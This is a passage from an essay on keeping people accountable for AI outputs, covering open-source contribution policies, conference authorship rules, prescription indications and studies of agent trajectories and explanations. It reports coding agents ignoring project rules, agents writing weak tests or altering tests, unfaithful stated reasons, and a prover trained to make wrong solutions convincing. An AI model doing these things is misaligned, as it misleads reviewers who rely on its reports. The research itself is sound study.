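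An AI's answer posted under a human's name is arguably worse than one labeled as AI-written, because the reviewer may take it for that person's own knowledge. Bitcoin Core's draft therefore forbids contributors to answer questions by copying AI responses. A template in *AI Generated Code Isn't Cheating*, from Mozilla.ai, makes the same request: "We want to discuss with you, not your AI". LLVM is less strict and lets contributors post AI-written text after they have read and reviewed it.

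A complete ban would also exclude useful answers, such as an AI's account of which file a value came from. The Bitcoin Core draft allows short AI excerpts if they are marked as quotations and a human explains their relevance. That seems a good compromise, because the reviewer can tell which words are the AI's.

### Authors of research papers

Journals decided early on that an AI can't be an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, explained in 2023 that a chatbot can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers, gave a similar reason that year. It added that an AI is not a legal entity, so it can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and license agreements.

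These reasons are about accountability rather than understanding, so an AI might explain a paper better than some of its human authors and still not qualify for authorship. ICMJE's general criteria require a human author to contribute substantially, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to ensure that questions about its accuracy are investigated and resolved. But an author can make that last commitment without being able to answer the questions.

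The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone further for its 2027 meeting. The program committee says in *Explaining the New Policies* that it did so because AI tools make it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. Such authors probably couldn't explain their result well or answer questions about it, and the committee doesn't want talks by people who can't answer basic questions about their own paper.

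Every STOC submission needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. Under STOC's video instructions, at least one listed author must be visible and give the talk, though AI may help with the slides. The conference treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Under STOC's call for papers, all authors must be human and are fully responsible for the contents, reviewers see their names, and each author is limited to five submissions.

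The video is better evidence of understanding than a signature, because it would be hard to give experts a 20-minute talk without understanding it, even with rehearsal. However, reviewers can't interrupt a recording to ask about a doubtful step, and only one author has to appear. Reviewers may also need a proof's author less than a pharmacist needs the prescriber, because STOC requires the paper to contain everything needed to check its claims.

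| Rule | A person to blame | A person who understands | A person who can change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | Yes | Not required, but they must test the change | Not addressed |
| Asterisk | Yes | Yes, apart from sections they flag | Yes, they must be able to debug it |
| LLVM | Yes | Yes, they must be able to answer questions | Yes, a human must approve what an agent does |
| Bitcoin Core's revised draft | Only implied | Yes, in their own words | Yes, they could have written the code |
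| ICMJE | Yes | Partly, through their contribution | Yes, they approve the final version |
| STOC | Yes | Partly, one author gives a talk | Not addressed |

The gaps in the last column matter little, because a contributor can normally revise a pull request, a maintainer can refuse it, and authors can correct a paper. It is harder to ensure that the named person understands the output. For an intent error, the checker most needs someone with that understanding, because being able to blame someone or edit the output doesn't show that the number should have been 90.

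### The moral crumple zone

A rule that only provides someone to blame can also be unfair to that person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

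One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but a control room light appeared to show that the valve had closed. It showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators, who had made mistakes while relying on misleading instruments.

A nominal author can end up in the same position. Suppose a clinic puts a doctor's name on every order that its software writes, and the doctor has no time to read them. If an order harms a patient, the doctor is the obvious person to blame, although the clinic chose the software and the workload. (Utah's agreement with Doctronic shields a named prescriber from some state discipline, so it avoids part of this problem.)

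A volunteer who submits unread code to an open-source project has enough control to deserve the blame, because they chose to submit it and could have read it first. An employee whose manager expects twenty agent-written changes a day has less choice.

The amount of work matters because one person can understand only so many outputs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in GitHub projects for AI research and development, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Contributors whom the paper calls fleet operators, apparently because they run many agents, had another human review fewer than 30% of their pull requests. For the rest, the accountable contributor may be the only person who could have understood the change. STOC's limit of five papers addresses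 this problem by restricting how much one person can vouch for.

The checker can be in a crumple zone too, because they are often the last human to handle an output before it does harm, and it is easy to ask afterwards why they didn't stop it. A pharmacist who dispenses an incorrect AI prescription renewal could have refused it, but may have had no way to find out what was wrong. Making the author accountable doesn't relieve the checker of responsibility either. Under the first Bitcoin Core draft, maintainers remain responsible for any code in a release.

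To have real control, a checker must be able to refuse an output without first proving it wrong. Asterisk may close a pull request without further review if its author shows little engagement, and LLVM gives its maintainers a standard response they can use to demand more justification. Giving a pharmacist the same freedom is much harder because the patient needs the medicine.

### Do the rules work?

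The most direct evidence comes from *Making AI Visible, Not Vanished*, a 2026 study by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich. According to Rahman and colleagues, its main finding was that when GitHub projects adopted explicit AI policies, contributors disclosed AI use more often and review discussions became more extensive. The study also found differences in code quality.

Longer exchanges could mean that reviewers asked more questions and got real answers, which is what the policies are for. But they could also mean that contributors needed several attempts to explain themselves. The policy may not have caused the change, since projects that adopt one may also be getting stricter in other ways.

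Disclosure has also been rising generally. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) looked for declared AI use in 5,682 GitHub projects behind widely used software packages. The share of changes with declared AI use rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. A project that adopted a policy during that year might have seen more disclosure even without the policy.

Agents mostly ignore the rules. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) built a test from 455 rules collected from 102 open-source communities, and found that compliance was low and uneven. The agents' software always loads one file, but agents looked up other files containing the rules in only 3.5% of runs. Projects would probably do better to put their rules in the file that is always loaded. But even an agent that follows every rule can't make its user understand the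 code.

STOC's rules have not yet had a full test. The committee calls them experiments and promises to learn from the results. STOC had about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new policies, and STOC's public list shows 1,665. The rules didn't stop the growth, though there might have been more papers without them. Nobody can say yet whether the authors understand their papers better.

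None of this evidence measures whether checkers catch more errors when a rule gives them someone to ask.

### Cost and enforcement

Rules like these take time from the people they are meant to protect. In the Bitcoin Core discussion, the developer janb84 complained about how much review time the proposal itself had used. Another developer, ajtowns, argued that if the policy had to change as quickly as AI tools do, keeping up with it would waste more time than it saved. Watching every STOC video once would take 555 to 833 hours, or roughly six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members.

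STOC avoids most of that extra work by not requiring reviewers to watch the videos. They can consult one when they suspect that the authors don't understand the paper. The authors have to make the video, but that should be fairly easy if they understand their work. LLVM justifies its own rules in a similar way, arguing that a change should be worth more to the project than the time spent reviewing it. A contributor who leaves all the thinking to reviewers only shifts the work to them.

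Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. In the discussion of the Bitcoin Core policy, kanzure wrote that "drive-by contributions by slopmaxxers" (people who submit large amounts of poor AI output) "will continue to happen regardless". At first kanzure only doubted that the policy would work, but came out against it the next day. Supporters largely agreed that such contributions would continue, but wanted a rule that moderators could cite when closing a pull request. Such a rule helps modestly, by letting maintainers refuse work without arguing each case from scratch.

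A disclosure rule may even reward dishonesty. In a 2025 LLVM discussion, *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality*, one participant argued that contributors have a reason to hide their use of AI if reviewers disregard poor code once they know an AI wrote it. Another replied that most people will disclose AI use if asked, and that asking has almost no downside even if everyone ignores the request. Debian, which develops a widely used version of Linux, chose to encourage disclosure without requiring it, according to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*.

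Outright bans depend most heavily on detecting AI use. nyalldawson, a developer of the mapping program QGIS, still proposed one in *Add QEP428* in the fall of 2026. A rule that contributors must be able to explain their work is easier to enforce, because the reviewer can refuse a change when the answers make no sense, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. But a contributor can still paste in a good AI answer, and the reviewer may never notice.

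Rules about authorship can also conflict with disclosure. Bitcoin Core's *Discourage adding AI agents as commit (co)-authors* (2026), adopted in July 2026, makes it clearer that a human is the author, but researchers and reviewers often detect AI use from the co-author lines it discourages. LLVM avoids the conflict by suggesting an "Assisted-by" line, which records the tool without making it an author.

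### Newcomers

Experienced contributors can usually explain their code, so the rules are hardest on beginners. A Bitcoin Core developer, mzumsande, described people who can't program well but hope AI will let them contribute anyway. They are also the most likely to read the policy, unlike spammers. The draft became stricter after he argued that it partly invited their contributions, though some of these beginners might have become good developers.

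The LLVM discussion began with a recent graduate's pull request, which drew more than 100 comments. The graduate had used AI for the first draft, had spent days planning and reviewing the code, and blamed its faults on inexperience. Other participants took the graduate's side, and one warned that most new developers will start out using AI whether or not the project's members like it.

But newcomers can lose out even without strict rules. One of the busiest reviewers of Clang, LLVM's compiler for C and C++, said in the same discussion that beginners used to learn quickly from his help. He now saw more contributors who relied on AI, didn't understand their changes and answered him with AI-written text. As he cut back on his help, even the beginners who wrote their own code got worse reviews. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Afroz and colleagues, which found that projects merged changes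 from one-time contributors 18.18% less often than the researchers estimated they otherwise would have.

LLVM tries to stay open to beginners. It advises them to start with small changes they can fully understand, and forbids AI fixes for the easy problems it sets aside for learning. It also lets contributors use tools to translate or edit their descriptions, which helps people who understand their code but write poor English. STOC may need to take similar care, because its reviewers can reject a paper for a poor talk alone, and a nervous speaker may understand the proof well. Authors can ask for an exception.

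Some alternatives exclude newcomers more bluntly. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, limits authors to 20 papers, or one if they have never published at a major conference in the field (*Submission policies for ICLR 2027*). Bitcoin Core's developers discussed requiring an existing contributor to vouch for each new one, or closing every newcomer's first pull request until someone chose to reopen it. Those rules would be easier to enforce than a requirement that people understand what they submit, but they would turn away newcomers who could answer every question about their work.

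## What should an AI show so that a checker can challenge it?

An output is easier to challenge if it comes with information that could show it to be wrong. In medicine, one example is the *indication*, the condition a drug is meant to treat. Safety organizations have asked doctors for decades to write it on prescriptions, and researchers have measured some of the effects of doing so.

### The reason on the prescription

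Health workers learn five "rights" of safe medication: the right patient, drug, dose, time and route. *Incorporating indications into medication ordering* (Schiff, Seoane-Vazquez and Wright, 2016) proposed adding a sixth, the right indication.

Suppose again that a doctor prescribes hydroxyzine 25 mg, four times a day, but means hydralazine. If the prescription also says "for high blood pressure", the pharmacist can see that the drug doesn't fit. The pharmacist still has to call the doctor, because the conflict doesn't show whether the drug or the reason is wrong. Schiff points out in the Betsy Lehman Center's *Overcoming barriers to indications-based prescribing* that patients can notice the conflict too if the label gives the reason.

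Pharmacists and doctors generally like the idea of putting the reason for a drug on the prescription, according to *Including the Reason for Use on Prescriptions Sent to Pharmacists*. But Patient Safety Solutions' *Including the Indication on Prescriptions* (2022) cites an analysis of more than four million prescriptions in which only 7.41% had an indication. Adding one takes time, and doctors sometimes start a treatment before they know what they are treating.

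Galanter, Bryson and colleagues (2014), in *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors*, studied software that prompts doctors for a missing diagnosis while they are ordering a drug. At a Chicago hospital and its clinics, an alert appeared when a doctor ordered one of a selected group of drugs for a patient with no listed diagnosis that the drug treats. The doctor could add a diagnosis, ignore the alert or cancel the order. The researchers looked for cases in which the doctor dropped the order and, within five minutes, ordered a drug with a similar name for the same patient. Two clinicians then read the chart to confirm that the patient had no plausible need for the first drug.

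They found 176 such errors in 127,458 alerts, or 1.4 per 1,000. A hundred of these were mix-ups between two forms of one drug, fluticasone. In two cases, a doctor had picked hydralazine instead of hydroxyzine. The study covered only orders that set off an alert, so it can't show how many mix-ups the alerts missed, and some of these doctors might have noticed the mistake anyway.

The alert would not have helped the doctor who picked hydroxyzine by mistake, because hydroxyzine wasn't one of the selected drugs. Galanter and colleagues chose drugs with few uses, since such alerts work poorly for drugs with many. The alert could also miss the opposite mix-up, where a doctor picks hydralazine for a patient with itching. If that patient also has high blood pressure, the list of diagnoses already contains a reason for hydralazine.

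*Comparison of a Prototype for Indications-Based Prescribing With 2 Commercial Prescribing Systems* (Garabedian, Wright and colleagues, 2019) describes a prototype in which the prescriber first chooses the indication and the software then suggests suitable drugs and doses. Thirty-two clinicians each worked through four invented cases with the prototype and four with their usual software. Pharmacists who didn't know which system had produced an order found errors in 5.5% of the prototype's orders and 29.7% of those from the usual software.

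One case was designed to provoke confusion between hydroxyzine and hydralazine, but look-alike errors were too rare to show a difference (1 in 128 orders with the prototype and 3 in 128 without it). Nearly all the improvement came from fewer errors of other kinds, such as wrong doses and incomplete treatments. The prototype's suggested doses may have prevented many of those errors, so the study provides little evidence of how much a written indication helps a pharmacist.

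The evidence on pharmacists is thinner. Warholak, Rupp and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the effect of providing a pharmacist with patient diagnosis*, followed one pharmacist for two four-week periods. The pharmacist intervened on 3.9% of electronic prescriptions before prescribers began adding the diagnosis and on 1.0% afterwards. The diagnosis probably answered questions the pharmacist would otherwise have asked, but it may also have made some wrong prescriptions look reasonable. At Chiba University Hospital, however, adding laboratory results to prescriptions led to far more queries. Counting queries can't show which of these changes left more prescriptions correct.

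The recorded indication can be wrong. *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems* (Feather, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 21 studies. Both of the studies that measured prescribing errors found an improvement, but inaccurate indications were a problem. In one study, prescribers recorded an appropriate indication in 94.5% of orders when they chose it from a list, and in 74.6% when they typed it.

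An AI could make this problem worse. If it wrongly chooses hydroxyzine, it can easily add "for itching", because hydroxyzine treats itching. The drug and the indication then match, so the pharmacist has less cause for doubt than if the indication were blank. The indication is a useful check only if it comes from a source other than the AI's choice of drug, such as the doctor's notes or the patient's own words, and the pharmacist can see that source.

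### Evidence from an agent's trajectory

Much of the information a code reviewer lacks may be in the agent's *trajectory*, the step-by-step record of what it read, reasoned, ran and changed. Trajectories are often too long to read during a review, so Estes and colleagues propose extracting a short summary and attaching it to the pull request. They began with the seven information needs that Pascarella and colleagues had identified and added four: evidence that the code works, the code's effect on the rest of the program, whether the description matches the code, and *provenance*, the record of what produced the change and from which instructions.

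They then compared these needs with what a trajectory contains. The table gives some of the results.

| What the reviewer wants to know | What the trajectory records | Does it answer the question? |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI made the change, and on what instructions | The agent, the model and the task prompt | Directly |
| Why the agent made the change this way | Its stated reasoning before each edit | Partly |
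| Whether another solution would be better | Edits it tried and discarded | Partly |
| Whether the change is necessary | Whether it saw a failure before its first edit | Partly |
| How the surrounding code behaves | Files it read, and search results it never opened | Partly |
| Whether the change works | Tests after the last edit, who wrote them, and whether the agent altered them | Partly |
| Who has the specialized knowledge to help | Nothing | Not at all |

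"Directly" means only that the record contains the information. Where the answer is "partly", the reviewer still has to interpret the record. For example, a discarded edit shows that the agent tried an alternative, but not that the alternative was worse.

The proposed summary should have five properties, adapted from a framework for judging the information that people give to agents. It should be clear enough to read without the full log, actionable in that it follows the questions a reviewer must answer, and faithful to the trajectory. It should also be efficient, meaning short enough to read beside the diff, and secure, with passwords and internal addresses removed.

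To keep the summary faithful, every item cites the recorded steps it came from. A program confirms that each step exists and contains the quoted text, though it may not be able to confirm that the text supports the conclusion. The summary also separates the agent's claims from what its tools' outputs show. For example, "the agent says the fix works" and "the project's own tests passed at step 52" would be different kinds of entry. If the agent had written the test itself, the summary would include that fact.

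Suppose an agent writes code that deletes idle accounts after 30 days, but the developer wanted 90. The summary would include the task prompt, so a reviewer could see that the prompt contained no number. It might also show that the agent's search returned the company's data policy, but the agent never opened it. The reviewer could then look up the right number in the policy without asking anyone. If nobody had written the rule down, the reviewer would learn only that the agent chose 30 days by itself.

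Nobody has yet tested whether such summaries help reviewers, though Estes and colleagues plan a trial. Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents about how software projects are changing or replacing pull requests. Twenty-two named the lost history of AI-written code as a problem, but none had tested whether saving agents' sessions helps reviewers find defects. Treude and Baltes plan to compare reviewers who see only the diff with reviewers who also see the prompt, a short rationale or the full session.

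### Do displayed explanations help people catch errors?

Experiments on other tasks suggest that people check better with source material than with an AI's argument for its answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check details that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. The researchers planted errors so that about 30% of the details were wrong. Some participants had only the full article, while others had the three most relevant paragraphs or an AI's explanation of why the answer was right.

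The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. People with the paragraphs judged about as well as people with the full article, but people with explanations caught fewer errors. This isn't very surprising, since the researchers had told the AI to justify each answer, but an AI that explains its own output may well do the same without being told. For complicated answers, the full article may still be best.

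In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested several kinds of explanation on difficult math, physics and chemistry problems. They chose participants who knew the basics but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and 25 people saw each kind of display.

| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
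|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning makes people accept more answers, whether or not the answers are correct. In their figures, the one-sided argument had this effect, but the full reasoning barely changed how often people accepted wrong answers. They also say that only the two-sided arguments helped with both correct and wrong answers, but the summary also helped with both, by a smaller amount. Each percentage for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgments, so a drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could be due to chance.

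*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) also found some benefit in showing more than one side. Participants reported illegal online content with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. The AI's errors reduced their accuracy less when it set out evidence for and against the options (an "evaluative" design) than when it explained a recommendation. However, the advantage was smaller for one kind of error, and when the AI's suggestion was too broad, the evaluative design didn't reduce the removal of legitimate content.

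A better model's explanations aren't necessarily easier to check. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 students judge answers to competition math problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time without the AI's justification and 80.9% with it, but the study is too small for that difference to be meaningful.

The researchers then used AI raters, whose judgments agreed moderately with the students', to score justifications from several models. They divided the correct answers and the wrong answers by whether a rater could judge them correctly without the justification, which gave four groups. The score is the average of the raters' accuracy in each group. A rater that accepts every answer gets 50%, even if the model is right nine times out of ten.

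The most accurate models tended to have the lowest scores, mainly because raters had more trouble with those models' wrong answers. Rewording the justifications or adding statements of confidence didn't help. Raters did better when the justification included outside information, such as a fact-check or conflicts with the model's other attempts at the same problem.

Citations seem to help for a similar reason. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people rated wrong claims about data as less accurate when the claims linked to the steps of the analysis than when they came with program code or no explanation. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier research that found explanations reduce blind acceptance only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the AI. Most of these results fit that finding, since readers can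 compare an answer with a quoted passage, but an argument for the answer mostly encourages them to agree.

### Why the full trajectory isn't enough

In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used AI reviewers to test whether it is best to give a checker all the source material. They collected 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix real problems in software projects. Of these, 101 failed hidden tests, most often because the agent had left something out.

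In one case, a piece of Python code should have rejected any value other than true or false. The agent added a check in the right place and wrote a test for it. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to "true", so the code still accepted 1. A reviewer could read every step the agent took without noticing the error.

The full trajectory didn't give any of the six AI reviewers the best balance between catching bad changes and accepting good ones. One reviewer caught only 17% of omissions with it. With organized summaries that nobody had checked, reviewers caught more defects but also rejected more good changes. In the main test of 122 attempts, GPT-4.1 rejected 69% of the bad changes with such a summary, but also 62% of the good ones. When it had the results of the hidden tests, it judged all 122 correctly.

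Because a real reviewer doesn't have hidden tests, the researchers had an AI write new ones. They kept only those that failed on the original code, as a test for a missing feature should. With these tests and some other automatic checks, their system caught 76% of the bad changes but also rejected 66% of the good ones. Rejecting a change that failed a new test was right 82% of the time, but accepting one that passed was right only 30% of the time.

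These results are a warning for the North Carolina State proposal, which extracts evidence from the existing trajectory and runs no new checks. Guo and colleagues class even the test results in a trajectory as the agent's own testimony, because the agent may have written a weak test. Separating claims from tool outputs lets a reviewer see who wrote the test, but the reviewer may still have to run another one. (Human reviewers may also use a trajectory differently from AI reviewers.)

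### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained a "prover" to solve math problems and a smaller "verifier" to judge the solutions. In one role, the prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in another, for wrong solutions that convinced it. The verifier learned to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones.

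Over several rounds, people got better at judging the solutions from the helpful role, even though the training had used only the smaller model as a judge. But the same training also made the planted errors subtler, and people got worse at spotting them.

Training for checkability can make a model less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this by leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions. Accuracy didn't drop, but the researchers haven't yet measured how much easier the rewritten solutions are for people to check.

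### When a computer can check every step

In the 1990s, computer scientists developed "proof-carrying code", in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run. A computer checks the proof, so the user doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the program.

According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

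Nobody had to ask Alpöge or Claude anything to settle whether the proof was correct. A step's validity doesn't depend on why Claude chose it, or on whether Claude would give its real reason if asked. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis. A mistake there would be an intent error, since the proof would be valid but prove the wrong thing. But the statement is tiny compared with the proof, and mathematicians agree on what the hypothesis says.

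Understanding the argument is a separate task. Nobody can read 17 million lines. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed a 76,000-line version by computer, according to his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Even that version would fill about 1,900 pages at 40 lines a page. Someone who wants to know why the hypothesis is true, or whether the same method would solve other problems, needs a good explanation and perhaps a person to question. The videos STOC requires serve that purpose for the papers it considers.

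Most checkers have no complete statement of what the output should do. A computer could prove that a program deletes exactly the accounts idle for 30 days, but the program would still be wrong if the developer wanted 90. A computer also can't prove which drug a doctor meant.

### A one-page record for a renewal

In the earlier example, Doctronic's AI renews apixaban for a patient who recently bought naproxen, and the pharmacist wants to know whether the AI took the naproxen into account. Utah's agreement doesn't require Doctronic to explain a renewal, but a record like the one below could come with it. The entries are invented, and the last column gives the evidence that each field helps checkers.

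| Field | Entry | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Renew apixaban 5 mg, twice a day, for 30 days. Same dose as before. | Not applicable, because this is the output to check |
| Indication | Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Patient's answer to question 2: "my AFib". | Some, from studies of human prescribers by Galanter, Garabedian, Warholak and their colleagues |
| Sources seen | Photo of the bottle: same drug and dose. Surescripts: last filled 28 days ago. Patient's answer to question 6, on painkillers: "none". | Some, from Irons and colleagues' study of quoted passages, but on a different task |
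| Sources not seen | Doctor's notes, kidney tests, purchases without a prescription. | None |
| Assumptions | The doctor has not stopped the drug or changed the dose. The patient's list of medicines is complete. | None, and unchecked warnings made AI reviewers reject more good code |
| Rejected alternatives | Escalate to a physician. Rejected because the patient reported no bleeding, interacting medicines or planned surgery. | Weak, from Palod and colleagues' test of arguments for and against |
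| What would reverse the decision | Bleeding, use of naproxen or a similar painkiller, planned surgery, or a newer instruction from the doctor. | None |
| Who can change it | The Doctronic physician on call, who has not reviewed this case, and the patient's own doctor. Telephone numbers for both. | Indirect, because checkers have trouble when they can't identify or reach an author |

The pharmacist can see that the AI asked about painkillers and that the patient said "none". The record also lists naproxen as a reason to reverse the decision. The pharmacist can ask the patient about the naproxen and then give the physician a specific new fact, so the physician doesn't have to work out what information the AI had.

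Software should copy as much of the record as possible from the log, with a link to each step, instead of having the AI write it afterwards. Anything the AI inferred should be labeled as inference. This follows the rule in the North Carolina State proposal, and Rahman and colleagues similarly recommend that code review tools separate an AI's claims from evidence that a person has validated, and show what remains uncertain. The record should not include a paragraph arguing that the renewal is safe, since one-sided explanations seem to make people accept more errors.

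"Rejected alternatives" is the field most likely to mislead, because the reasons models give often leave out what influenced them. It should contain only alternatives that appear in the log. The company can test "what would reverse the decision" by rerunning the case with naproxen in the patient's answers. If the AI still renews the apixaban, the entry is false.

Pharmacists may stop reading the "sources not seen" list if it is always the same. A better list would include only missing information that could change the decision at hand. For apixaban, it would include missing kidney tests, because kidney function can affect the dose, but not a missing eye test.

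Suppose the patient's doctor decided last week to stop the apixaban, but the decision is only in notes the AI didn't see. The pharmacist won't find that decision in the record, but can see that the AI assumed the apixaban would continue, and can then ask the patient about the last visit or call the doctor.
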